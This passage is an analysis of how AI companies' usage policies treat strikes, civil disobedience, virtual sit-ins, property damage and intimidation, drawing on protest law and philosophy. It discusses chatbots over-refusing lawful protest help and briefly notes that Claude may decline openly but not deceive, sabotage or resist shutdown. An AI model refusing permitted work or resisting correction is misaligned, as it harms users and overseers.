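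Anthropic added medical devices to the clause before it switched to emergency services and transportation systems. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Compromising Critical Infrastructure*, an archive of the clause, has a copy from March 2026 that lists medical devices and still names air traffic control. The wording was the same in late April. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists no version of the policy between those of September 2025 and November 2026. The switch therefore almost certainly came with the text that Anthropic published on 8 October 2026 and brought into force on 12 November.

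| Service | Essential in the ILO's strict sense? | June 2024 examples of disruption | November 2026 examples of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Named | Named |
| Water | Yes | Named | Named |
| Telephones | Yes | Named | Named |
| Air traffic control | Yes | Named | Within "transportation systems" |
| Hospitals | Yes | Not named | Medical devices named |
| Fire-fighting | Yes | Not named | Within "emergency services" |
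| Buses and railways | No | Not named | Within "transportation systems" |
| Banking | No | Not named | Not named |

Everything on the 2024 list corresponds to a service the ILO's committee considers essential. Emergency services also meet the ILO's test, but transportation systems do not, because the committee excludes most transport. The change may be smaller than it looks, since both lists begin with "such as" and only give examples. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules. If this is one of them, the company already thought the clause covered transport.

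Read literally, the clause covers the bus drivers' plan. A bus network is a transportation system, a strike disrupts it, and a picket rota helps the strike happen. The clause sets no minimum duration or level of danger for the disruption and makes no exception for lawful action, so it applies even though the union has served its notice.

Read literally, the clause would prohibit a railway company from asking Claude to plan a weekend closure for track repairs, because the closure would disrupt a transportation system. Anthropic can't have meant that, so some limit must be implied, and the rest of the section suggests one. Its title is "Do Not Compromise Critical Infrastructure", and "compromise" is the usual word in computer security for breaking into a system. The other two items prohibit unauthorised access to election, healthcare or financial systems and interference with military bases.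 Courts often interpret a doubtful word by the words around it, and here "disruption" appears next to "destruction" in a list that is mostly about attacks. On this reading, the clause covers someone who tampers with railway signals but not a signaller who goes on strike.

This reading also explains the list better. The ILO's committee drew up its own list to decide when a stoppage is dangerous enough to ban, and a rail strike usually isn't. But sabotaging a track can kill hundreds of people, so a company worried about attacks has good reason to name transportation systems.

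Some evidence still supports the literal reading. The item on access contains the word "unauthorized", but the item on disruption doesn't, although the drafters could easily have added it. The new example of emergency services also weakens the contextual reading a little. Unlike a power grid, an ambulance service consists mostly of people, who can disrupt it by staying at home. Protesters can also interfere with a military base by sitting in front of its gates, so even the neighbouring items aren't only about hacking.

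The text also doesn't specify how the clause is limited. If the clause covers only disruption that the operator hasn't authorised, the railway company can plan its repairs, but the bus drivers still can't plan their strike, because employers don't authorise strikes. If it covers only attacks on equipment or computer systems, both plans are allowed.

That uncertainty matters more under the new policy. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act when it learned of a violation, and now it may act when it suspects one. An organiser who shows that the strike is lawful could still get a warning, because the clause doesn't mention lawfulness.

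### "Serious and irreversible"

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also refers to disruption of critical infrastructure, but sets a much higher threshold. It defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report such incidents to the authorities, within two days if they involve critical infrastructure.

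The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from an EU directive, which covers whatever is necessary to provide an "essential service". The directive uses that phrase more broadly than the ILO does. It includes services that are crucial for economic activity, and public transport is among its sectors. A bus network could therefore count as critical infrastructure in the EU, but a bus strike would hardly ever be a serious incident, because the disruption must be irreversible and the buses run again when the strike ends. The cancelled buses never run, but if that counted as irreversible, every disruption would be irreversible and the requirement would be redundant.

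This threshold would be too high on its own. If an emergency phone line fails for six hours and then recovers, the disruption was reversible, even if callers died in the meantime. The Act covers such cases by listing deaths separately, but a usage policy that copied only the phrase about infrastructure would miss them.

The OECD paper by Perset and Aranda counts any disruption of critical infrastructure as a harm, but it has a separate category of *serious AI incident*, for which the disruption must be serious and irreversible. If the bus drivers used a chatbot to draw up their rota, the strike could therefore count as an AI incident, but not as a serious one. Such a broad definition does little damage in a system for recording events, where someone can later sort the trivial entries from the grave ones, but there is no later sorting when a chatbot uses the same definition to refuse requests.

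Both definitions describe events that have already happened, so investigators can find out how long the disruption lasted and whom it hurt. A company writing a usage policy has to judge plans, whose effects it can only estimate. This uncertainty is a reason to allow some margin for error, but a temporary stoppage by people who intend to return to work is among the most reversible kinds of disruption.

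### Other companies' wording

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* of December 2024 prohibits content that facilitates the disruption of Google's or other people's infrastructure or services. The services need not be critical, so the rule, read literally, covers more than Anthropic's and would include a strike at a hairdresser's. But it appears under a heading about security, beside spam, phishing and malware, so there is also a stronger case than with Anthropic's for reading it as a rule about security. Google allows exceptions where the benefit to the public substantially outweighs the harm, which might help an organiser if Google applied the rule literally.

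Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025, prohibits assistance with activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, and lists the operation of critical infrastructure and transportation technologies among them. The threshold is close to the ILO's for essential services, and an ordinary bus strike falls below it. The wording applies more naturally to a company that uses Llama to run its buses than to drivers who use it to plan a strike.

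xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibits critically harming human life or promoting such harm. A bus strike wouldn't normally come under that rule either, while a plan to leave an intensive-care ward without any staff might. Rules like Meta's and xAI's require somebody to judge how dangerous a particular stoppage is, which is harder than recognising the name of a service on a list. For a strike, it is also the judgement that the ILO's committee has been making since the 1950s.

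## Civil disobedience: illegal conduct and harmful conduct

People have long broken laws on principle, often without hurting anybody, and philosophers disagree about what separates this from ordinary crime. A chatbot seldom has the facts to judge how dangerous a protest is. Checking whether the protest breaks the law looks easier, and both Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit unlawful uses of their products in some form. The campaigners who want to sit down in a main road without a permit and the activists who mean to occupy a construction site would probably both fail that check.

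### Rawls's definition

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. He added that it stays within the limits of fidelity to law.

Protesters act *publicly* if they act in the open and give fair notice. Rawls compared civil disobedience to a public speech. Civil disobedience has to be *nonviolent* because people who injure others have stopped addressing them, and Rawls thought even interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. A road sit-in fits this condition poorly, because it keeps drivers from going where they want. Protesters act *conscientiously* if they sincerely believe in what they are doing, and *politically* if they appeal to the principles of justice behind the constitution, and not only to their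 religion or their own interests. Workers who occupy a factory purely for higher pay are therefore not engaged in civil disobedience in Rawls's sense.

Civil disobedience must be contrary to law, but protesters needn't break the law they object to. Rawls pointed out that committing treason would be a poor way to protest a harsh treason law, so people may break traffic or trespass laws instead. They show fidelity to law by accepting arrest and punishment. For Rawls, this separates them from militants, who reject the whole system and try to escape its penalties.

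A sit-in can meet the definition of civil disobedience and still be unjustified. Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified only against clear and serious injustice, such as denying a minority the vote, and normally only after ordinary appeals had failed. He also thought that if many groups had equally good grounds, they might have to take turns so that respect for the law didn't break down. He intended these conditions for a society that was already nearly just.

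### What the critics dispute

Joseph Raz removed nonviolence from the definition in *The Authority of Law* (1979), defining civil disobedience as any politically motivated breach of law that is meant to help change a law or policy, or to express protest against it. He observed that a lawful strike by ambulance drivers could do much more damage than a minor act of vandalism, so nonviolence does not reliably indicate that an act is harmless. Raz also argued that people in a liberal state have no general right to civil disobedience, because the law already protects their right to take part in politics. He held that they may exercise that right anyway where the law denies it.

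Kimberley Brownlee, who wrote the court report on the Canadian climate activists, rejects the requirement that civil disobedience be public. Police who know about a protest in advance can prevent it, so activists may have to plan in secret and take responsibility afterwards. In *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), Brownlee looks instead for protesters who hold a sincere conviction, are willing to bear risks for it, and try to communicate it to others.

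Robin Celikates defines civil disobedience as principled, deliberately unlawful collective protest that aims to change laws, policies or institutions. Unlike John Rawls, he does not require the protest to be nonviolent or public, or the protesters to accept punishment. Rawls has in mind protesters who already enjoy the full rights of citizens, and a night in jail has no further consequences for them. An undocumented migrant who blocks a road and accepts the legal consequences could be deported.

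Candice Delmas largely keeps the usual standards of civility in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) but argues that disobedience can be justified without meeting them. Americans who hid people fleeing slavery after the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 worked secretly and avoided punishment, because getting caught would have ended their help. Calling them civil would stretch the word and suggest that they had to be civil to be justified.

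A policy exception for "civil disobedience" would therefore mean little without a definition of the term. The road sit-in might qualify under Rawls's definition if the campaigners gave notice and stayed to be arrested. Raz's definition would cover both the sit-in and the site occupation, including the part involving machinery.

### Unlawful but harmless, lawful but harmful

Real cases fill every combination of law and harm. "Harmful" here means that somebody suffered a serious loss, whether or not it was justified.

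| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | The March on Washington, 1963 | Nurses' strikes in New York State, 1984–2004 |
| Unlawful | Susan B. Anthony's vote, 1872 | The bombing of Sterling Hall, 1970 |

Whether a protest is legal does not determine whether it causes harm. About 250,000 people joined the March on Washington, which the organisers had planned with the police. Susan B. Anthony voted in Rochester, New York, when women had no right to vote. A judge fined her $100, which she never paid, so she arguably fell short of Rawls's standard of accepting the penalty. American law allows nurses to strike, but patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York were more likely to die. Opponents of the Vietnam War bombed Sterling Hall, a University of Wisconsin building that housed an army research centre, killing a physicist, Robert Fassnacht.

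A rule against illegal conduct handles the march and the bombing correctly. But it would stop a chatbot from helping Anthony, while allowing it to help with a legal strike that causes deaths. Companies already accept helping with some legal but deadly conduct. OpenAI, for example, wants its model to write the tobacco company's business plan, even though cigarettes kill far more people than nurses' strikes do.

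Criminal lawyers have long distinguished acts that are wrong in themselves, such as murder, from acts that are wrong only because a law prohibits them. This distinction explains why illegal conduct isn't always harmful. Marching without a permit usually belongs to the second group. Permits keep two marches from using the same street at once, but people who march without one on an empty street on a Sunday morning may not harm anyone.

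### Three bans on illegality

The section of Anthropic's usage policy on illegal activity names drugs, human trafficking and prostitution, and intellectual property. It also bans using the company's products to violate "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". This clause has no threshold of seriousness, so it covers everything from tax evasion to parking rules. Because it includes regulations, it could even apply to the residents with a permit if their march ran twenty minutes past the agreed finish. Anthropic does limit some other clauses. For example, it bans cruelty to its models only if the cruelty is "sustained and needless", and Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company's assurance that it means the rule for extreme cases.

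The final item mentions only violating the law, whereas the item on trafficking covers both engaging in it and facilitating it. The final item could therefore be read strictly, to let a user ask Claude for a plan as long as the user doesn't rely on Claude during the sit-in itself. But planning can be a crime. In July 2024, a London court jailed Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the climate group Just Stop Oil, for five years, and four other people for four years each, for conspiracy to cause a public nuisance. They had held a video call to recruit people to climb the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway. The Court of Appeal later shortened the sentences, Hallam's to four years. If they had used a chatbot to prepare for the call, they would have used it to violate the law even on the strict reading.

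OpenAI prohibits "illicit activities, goods, or services". "Illicit" can mean illegal or contrary to accepted morals, and the policy doesn't define it. The clause appears under the heading "Protect people", and the mention of goods and services suggests contraband. Klyman quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which says the company trained the model to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice", and Meta's report on Llama 2, which gives terrorism, theft and human trafficking as examples of illicit and criminal activities. Sitting in a road has little in common with these examples. OpenAI also describes its rules as no substitute for legal requirements, which implies that users have a duty to obey the law apart from the policy. A peaceful sit-in could therefore fall outside the clause, but a reviewer who read "illicit" as "illegal" would include it. The policy's treatment of the site occupation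 doesn't depend on this word, because OpenAI separately prohibits destroying other people's property.

Ghosh and colleagues define AILuminate's category of nonviolent crimes by example, listing personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and computer crimes. The property crimes are theft, arson and vandalism, so the category clearly covers damage to machinery, but trespass and obstruction don't appear. Because the list begins with "such as", an annotator could add them, though whether they belong there depends on local law. Deliberately obstructing a highway is a crime in England unless the person has a lawful excuse. In New York, people who block traffic often face a charge of disorderly conduct, which state law classes as a violation rather than a crime. On a literal reading, a Manhattan sit-in could fall outside AILuminate's category and still come under Anthropic's clause.

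The category also covers responses that *endorse* a crime. Rosa Parks broke the law when she kept her seat on a Montgomery bus in 1955, and a court convicted her. An essay that says she was right therefore endorses an offence. Annotators would presumably accept it, but the written exceptions don't quite cover it. One is for characters in stories, and another, for educational material, applies only to hate.

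### Explaining, advising and planning

Before a sit-in, campaigners might ask a chatbot what the law says about blocking roads, what sentence they could expect, and how to organise the protest. The published rules treat these requests differently.

AILuminate and Anthropic both allow explanations of the law. AILuminate accepts responses that contain information about nonviolent crimes, and Anthropic exempts general explanations of what a law says from its requirements for high-risk advice.

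Predicting a sentence is harder because it depends on the person and the protest. In England and Wales, the maximum prison sentence is six months for obstructing the highway and ten years for causing a public nuisance. Prosecutors might charge a long blockade as either. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review advice on an individual's "legal rights, obligations, or liability" before it reaches someone who might rely on it. This clearly applies to a campaign group that runs a legal-support chatbot for its volunteers. It fits less well when a campaigner asks Claude directly, because nobody can review the answer before the campaigner sees it. OpenAI has a similar rule for people who build or offer tools that give others advice requiring a licence.

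AILuminate accepts legal advice if it comes with a disclaimer, and Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators not to check whether the advice is accurate. A response with a disclaimer would therefore pass even if it wrongly gave the maximum sentence for public nuisance as six months, while a correct response would fail if it had no disclaimer.

None of these rules bars advice about penalties merely because the planned act is illegal. That is sensible, because campaigners can't willingly accept consequences they don't know about, and some will change their minds when they learn the penalties. Advice can become part of the planning if campaigners ask which of two tactics carries the lighter sentence, but a solicitor could properly answer that, and the answer doesn't help anyone carry out either tactic.

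AILuminate doesn't allow a plan of action for a crime, and a rota, a choice of junction and a list of what to bring to an illegal sit-in amount to one. Unfortunately, a chatbot that declines the whole plan also won't suggest the best way to make the sit-in safer, which is to plan a lane for ambulances and a way out for drivers with an emergency.

### What the companies want their models to do

OpenAI has revised its instructions on lawbreaking several times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes the first version, from 2024, under which the assistant should not promote, facilitate or engage in illegal activity. In February 2025, OpenAI split this rule into one part on the assistant's own violations of the law and a separate section on help for users. Mowshowitz lists that section in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* as "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior".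 A model that writes a plan for a sit-in usually commits no offence itself, so whether it may write the plan still depends on what "illicit" means.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as organised around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI said that its hard rules, which it calls *root-level*, mostly prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, violations of law and attempts to undermine how the model ranks its instructions. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on "violating applicable laws" and exposing private information.

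Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad change, although he finds most of the key elements in both versions. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. For civil disobedience, the change is a step in the wrong direction because it gives more prominence to illegality, which a harmless sit-in shares with fraud. OpenAI's fixed principles, which it calls red lines, haven't changed. They rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, which protects protesters from governments but doesn't establish what help protesters can get from the models.

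Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic uses the document in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. It lists the rule of law, legitimate authority, political freedom and personal autonomy among the values Claude should weigh. Claude should also consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. Under this approach, Claude would treat a short sit-in on a side street differently from a long blockade of a hospital, even if both broke the same law.

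The constitution assesses authority by whether people gained power through a fair process, can be held to account, and act openly. It says that just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic also wants conscience to serve as a backstop in case the law permits something terrible or changes for the worse. These passages distinguish law from ethics and give Claude grounds to refuse a lawful request, but they offer less guidance on helping a citizen who wants to break an unjust law.

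The two Anthropic documents could therefore conflict over a sit-in. Claude might weigh the harms, decide the plan is acceptable and write it, and the user might still breach the usage policy.

Neither company wants its own models to practise civil disobedience. Anthropic lets Claude openly decline work that Claude judges seriously wrong, but not deceive people, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Rawls called openly declining to follow an order *conscientious refusal*, and distinguished it from civil disobedience. OpenAI expects its models to report disagreements and to support human attempts to correct them.

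### Using the law as the line

The best argument for basing a content policy on the law is that the same test then applies to every cause. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the anti-abortion group Operation Rescue blocked the entrances of American clinics and compared its blockades to the civil rights sit-ins. Police in Wichita, Kansas, made more than 2,000 arrests in the summer of 1991. A company whose chatbot helped climate campaigners block a road but wouldn't help Operation Rescue block a clinic would seem to be taking sides. It could point to the patients who needed care, but it would then have to compare harms in every dispute, which it could avoid by refusing to help with either blockade because both are illegal.

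Statutes are also public, so users can look up what is prohibited, and elected legislators write them, whereas companies write usage policies. The company also has reason to limit its own legal risk. Many countries make it an offence to assist or encourage a crime, and a company whose model had drawn up a plan for a blockade could not be sure how a court would apply such a law to software.

However, the law on protest is less predictable than this suggests. In September 2017, four protesters lay down in a road leading to an arms fair in east London and blocked it for about 90 minutes. A judge acquitted them of obstructing the highway, and the High Court overturned the acquittals. In 2021 the Supreme Court restored them in *DPP v Ziegler*, holding that the right to protest can provide a lawful excuse even for deliberate obstruction. The courts took almost four years to decide whether the protest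 was lawful, so a chatbot can't be expected to predict the answer beforehand. A chatbot that refused to help with anything that might be illegal would also refuse to help with protests that the law protects.

Applying a law evenly doesn't make the law itself even-handed. Britain's Public Order Act 2023, for example, has a trade-dispute defence that climate campaigners can't use. In other countries the bias is much worse. Thai law punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison, and in September 2023 a Bangkok court sentenced the lawyer Arnon Nampa to four years for a speech at a protest about the monarchy. Read literally, Anthropic's clause on other laws would prohibit anyone in Thailand from using Claude to write such a speech. But the same policy prohibits using Claude to identify content for a government to censor, so it would be strange for Anthropic to refuse to help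 write the speech.

A company could ignore laws that violate international human rights standards. That seems right for the Thai speech, but the company would then have to decide which laws deserve respect, the kind of judgement it hoped to avoid.

Treating all illegal conduct alike also ignores the law's own distinctions between more and less serious offences. English courts can impose up to ten years in prison for fraud but only six months for obstructing the highway. A category that covers "nonviolent crimes" or "any other applicable laws" loses that difference. The illegality of a protest is a good reason to ask more about it, but on its own it is poor evidence that anyone will get hurt.

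### Virtual sit-ins

A denial-of-service attack sends a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. Some activists call this a *virtual sit-in*. The Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of artists and activists, organised several in 1998 to support the Zapatista rebels in Mexico.

The comparison with a sit-in is most convincing in a German case. In June 2001, some 13,000 people took part in a two-hour action against Lufthansa's website to protest against deportations on the airline's flights. The organisers had announced the action beforehand. A Frankfurt court convicted one of them in 2005 of inciting others to coercion, but a higher court acquitted him in 2006 because the action involved neither force nor a threat of serious harm. The German parliament widened the offence of computer sabotage in 2007. Anyone who used German law to decide whether the action was acceptable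 would have had to keep changing their answer, even though the conduct was the same.

The attacks on PayPal, Visa and Mastercard in December 2010 are harder to defend. The hacker collective Anonymous launched them after the companies stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks. Most participants hid their identities, so the attacks were neither public nor faithful to law in Rawls's sense, although they might still count as civil disobedience for Celikates. Delmas argues that the label doesn't suit most political hacking. Much of the traffic apparently came from *botnets*, networks of computers taken over without their owners' knowledge. Organisers who want to block a road with 200 people have to find 200 who are willing to be arrested, whereas one person with a botnet can look like a crowd of 50,000 and uses the property of people who never agreed to take part.

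Some hackers object even to the volunteer version. Oxblood Ruffin, of the group Cult of the Dead Cow, argued that anyone who knocks a website offline attacks free speech. That objection is serious when the target is a newspaper, but weaker when the target is an airline that loses part of an afternoon's bookings and can still talk to the press.

Anthropic prohibits conducting denial-of-service attacks and developing tools for them, with an exception for authorised security work but none for protest. Because the prohibition is on the act itself, it applies whether or not the act is illegal locally, and it would have applied to the Lufthansa action even after the acquittal. OpenAI refers to "malicious or abusive cyber activity", which leaves a little room to argue that a protest is neither malicious nor abusive.

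Anthropic's flat ban is reasonable even if the Lufthansa protesters did nothing wrong. A plan for a road sit-in is useful in only one place, and only if enough people turn up, but a tool that can take down an airline's website can also take down a hospital's. AI agents could also now replace the 13,000 volunteers. Under the ban, a chatbot can still explain the Frankfurt judgment or help a student argue that the court was right.

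## Violence, intimidation and damage to property

Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit violence, which seems to be a better sign of danger than illegality, but neither company's usage policy defines the word. People who agree that punching a driver is violent may disagree about whether letting down the driver's tyres is.

### Violence in assembly law

International law protects only peaceful assembly, so the definition of violence affects which assemblies it protects. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* gives the most detailed official definition. The Committee monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its general comments guide courts and governments but don't bind them.

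The UN Human Rights Committee considers an assembly peaceful unless it involves widespread and serious violence. Violence typically means physical force against others that is likely to result in injury, death or serious damage to property. "Mere pushing and shoving" doesn't count, and neither does holding up traffic or pedestrians. The campaigners who want to sit down in a main road are therefore planning a peaceful assembly. They have no permit, but the Committee accepts that people can break domestic rules on assemblies and still be peaceful.

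The definition is ambiguous about sabotage. Someone who wrecks an excavator on an empty site at night is violent if serious damage to property is enough by itself, but not if the force must always be "against others". According to ICNL's *General Comment No. 37*, a guide for activists and officials, a serious risk to property can justify restricting an assembly even without a risk to people. That slightly favours counting serious property damage alone as violence, though a reason for restricting an assembly needn't be a definition of violence.

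The Committee is clearer about crowds. HRJC's *Summarized Text General Comment 37 in English Language* (2023) explains that isolated violence by some participants doesn't count against the organisers, the other participants or the assembly as a whole. If ten of 5,000 marchers throw bottles, the rest are still at a peaceful assembly. Participants lose their protection only when violence is manifestly widespread, and violence by the police or their agents provocateurs doesn't count against them. A chatbot that followed this rule would still help the residents with their march flyer if somebody had thrown a bottle during last year's march.

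### Whether damaging a thing is violence

Gandhi thought sabotage was violence even if it hurt nobody. During the 1942 campaign to make Britain leave India, some of his supporters cut telegraph wires and tore up railway tracks, and he later told them that this had no place in a nonviolent struggle. There are practical reasons for his view. Saboteurs usually work in secret, can't be sure that a building is empty, and frighten the people who work there. A missing rail can also derail a passenger train.

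Defenders of strict nonviolence also argue that it works better than violence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them attempts to overthrow a government or end an occupation. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. But they classed the sabotage of infrastructure as a violent tactic, along with bombings and kidnappings, so their figures can't show how often campaigns that damage only property succeed.

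Martin Luther King opposed riots but didn't consider property as important as people. In a 1967 lecture, he observed that rioters that summer had mostly attacked property. "A life is sacred," he said, whereas property exists to serve life.

The Swedish writer Andreas Malm accepts in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) that destroying property is violence, but thinks it is a much milder kind because a car can't suffer. He wants climate activists to sabotage machines that burn fossil fuels but not hurt anyone, and describes letting down the tyres of SUVs in a rich district of Stockholm. Delmas, who defends uncivil disobedience, also thinks a violent act can be justified.

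Avia Pasternak's *Political Rioting* (2018) goes beyond sabotage to defend some riots, which she acknowledges usually involve vandalism, looting and fights with the police. She compares rioting to self-defence, arguing that victims of serious injustice may riot if it is necessary, has a reasonable chance of helping and doesn't do disproportionate damage. The comparison is weakest for bystanders' property, because self-defence is directed at the attacker, while rioters often burn down shops whose owners had no part in the injustice.

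Calling an act violent doesn't settle whether it is wrong, so Malm and Gandhi can agree that an act is violent and still disagree completely about whether it is justified. The American philosopher Robert Audi gave a usable definition of violence in 1971. It covers attacks on people and animals, and also damage to property if it is highly vigorous, incendiary, or both malicious and vigorous. Audi's definition depends on how the damage is done, while the UN Committee's depends on how serious it is.

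### Paint, a fence, a machine and a fire

The activists who want to occupy a construction site might do any of four things there.

They might throw washable paint at the site office. This isn't violence under the Committee's definition or, in most cases, Audi's, but it may still be a crime. An English court held in 1986 that peace campaigners had damaged a pavement by drawing on it with water-soluble paint, because the council had paid to clean it off, even though rain would have removed it. Paint can also do more serious damage, such as ruining an engine.

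They might cut the fence. This makes little noise and a fence panel is cheap to replace, so again neither definition applies. The danger depends on what is behind the fence. If it is a deep excavation or a live railway, a child could wander through the gap the next day and be killed.

Protesters might disable a machine. In January 1996, three women from a British peace group broke into an aircraft factory in Lancashire and used hammers to do about £1.5 million of damage to a Hawk jet due to go to Indonesia. They left a video explaining why and waited for security guards to find them. A jury acquitted them and a fourth woman who had helped plan the action. The damage was serious, but it is hard to see whom they endangered. Secretly loosening the wheel nuts on a dumper truck, by contrast, would do almost no damage but might kill the driver.

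Or they might **set fire to the site**. Fires spread, firefighters have to go in, and arsonists can be wrong about who is inside. The men who bombed Sterling Hall in 1970 chose the early hours because they wrongly expected the building to be empty. Arson counts as violence under every definition here except the reading of the UN comment that requires force against others.

The cost of repairs is therefore a poor measure of danger. For a policy meant to keep people safe, it is more useful to ask whether the damage could hurt somebody, at the time or later.

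### A boycott in Mississippi

Intimidating people means frightening them into doing or not doing something. Definitions differ on what they must fear. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), a case about cross burning, the US Supreme Court described the kind of intimidation a state may punish as a threat meant to put someone in fear of bodily harm or death. Under a looser definition, fear of losing money or friends is enough.

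English judges have used a looser meaning of intimidation. In *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), union officials had told an airline that its draughtsmen would strike, in breach of their contracts, unless it removed a colleague who had left the union. The House of Lords held that this could amount to the tort of intimidation, although nobody had threatened to hurt anyone. Parliament protected unions from such claims the following year. A usage policy that adopted this meaning would prohibit help with many strike threats.

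The leading case on where persuasion ends is *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982). In 1966, Black residents of Port Gibson, Mississippi, began a boycott of white-owned shops after local officials failed to meet their demands, which included desegregated public facilities and the hiring of Black police officers. Volunteers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers who went in. Organisers read the names out at meetings and printed them in a newspaper. Some boycott-breakers had shots fired into their houses, and one had a brick thrown through a car windscreen. Charles Evers, a leader of the civil rights organisation NAACP, told a crowd that people who broke the boycott would have their necks broken.

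The merchants sued, and a Mississippi judge ordered the boycotters to pay about $1.25 million for seven years of lost business. The US Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that speech doesn't lose its protection "simply because it may embarrass others or coerce them into action". The organisers could therefore watch the shops and publish the names. The merchants could claim for losses caused by violence, but only from the people responsible for it. A member wasn't liable merely for belonging to the group, unless the group itself had unlawful aims and the member specifically intended to further them. The UN Committee later took a similar view of violence in crowds.

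Evers's remark was harder to excuse. The Court protected it as heated rhetoric in a long speech, partly because no violence had followed, and added that violence afterwards would have raised a substantial question about his liability. That reasoning is awkward for anyone who has to judge such words before knowing whether violence will follow. A published list of names may also feel like more than social pressure in a town where people have been firing at houses. The Court's answer depends on what the organisers intended, but the people on the list may fear violence that the organisers did not intend.

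Unions have long published the names of strike-breakers in a similar way. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a case in which a union had filmed people crossing its picket line during a strike at an Edmonton casino, and had put up signs warning that their pictures might appear on a website. The Court struck down Alberta's privacy law because it prevented this without allowing for the union's freedom of expression. The union would have had a much weaker case if it had published home addresses, because an address adds nothing to the argument that someone let their colleagues down, and angry readers could use it to find that person.

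The British government's code of practice on picketing advises unions to post no more than six pickets at an entrance, because a crowd can frighten people who want to work. A chatbot drawing up a picket rota for striking bus drivers could follow that advice.

### The companies' clauses

Anthropic prohibits facilitating or promoting "any act of violence or intimidation targeting individuals, groups, animals, or property". The clause appears under a heading about inciting violence and hateful behaviour. Including property in the list implies that damaging it can be violence, as Gandhi and Malm hold. The clause doesn't specify how much damage makes an act violent, though "any" suggests that a small amount might be enough. The drafters probably applied one list of targets to both "violence" and "intimidation" without considering each combination, since it is unclear how anyone could intimidate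 property.

The verb "promote" makes the clause cover opinions as well as plans. In 1773, American colonists threw 342 chests of tea into Boston harbour and hurt nobody. A schoolchild's essay praising them promotes an act of large-scale property destruction. A philosophy student's essay defending Malm would also promote property destruction. Anthropic surely doesn't want Claude to refuse either essay, but the clause has no exception for history or argument.

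Anthropic separately prohibits using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals. A list of strike-breakers is meant to shame the people on it, so this rule covers the list even if nobody feels threatened. Read literally, the rule also covers a leaflet that shames a minister for breaking a promise.

OpenAI bans "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" without defining any of them. Listing intimidation next to threats suggests a narrow meaning of intimidation, while including harassment suggests a broader one. A separate rule bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". This rule is better drafted in one respect, because a reviewer can apply it to a smashed excavator without deciding whether damaging property is violent.

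But "breach" could cover much more than damage. The word fits computer systems best, and the rule later mentions cyber activity. If it also applies to land, it could include climbing a fence, and the rule would then cover a sit-down strike in an undamaged factory. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* paraphrases the rule as a ban on "destruction of property or systems", which would not cover the sit-down strike.

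| | UN comment: violence? | Anthropic: violence targeting property? | OpenAI: destruction, compromise or breach? | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washable paint on a wall | No | Probably not | Probably not | Very little |
| A cut fence | No | Unclear | Probably | Depends on what it fences off |
| A jet disabled with hammers | Yes, if damage alone is enough | Probably | Yes | Little |
| Arson | Yes, if damage alone is enough | Yes | Yes | High |

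Both companies therefore prohibit some acts that put nobody in danger. Wrecking a builder's only excavator still sets back the builder's interests and usually violates a right, so it is normally a harm in Feinberg's sense, unless the activists can justify it. A company can reasonably decline to help plan such damage without examining the activists' cause. But it is a mistake for a company or a government to treat all such damage as equivalent to an attack on people.

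### The ban on Palestine Action

Activists founded Palestine Action in Britain in 2020 to shut down Elbit Systems, an arms company that supplies Israel. They trespassed, smashed equipment and threw red paint, first at Elbit's sites and later at banks and other organisations they linked to it. On 20 June 2025, activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes. Three days later, the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that she would ban the group under the Terrorism Act 2000, and the ban took effect on 5 July. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), her officials had told her they knew of no precedent for banning an organisation because of serious damage to property.

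Section 1 of the Act defines terrorism as the use or threat of action that meets three conditions. The action must be meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. It must be designed to influence a government or to intimidate the public or a section of the public. And it must do at least one of the following:

- involve serious violence against a person
- involve serious damage to property
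- endanger somebody else's life
- create a serious risk to public health or safety
- be designed to seriously interfere with or disrupt an electronic system

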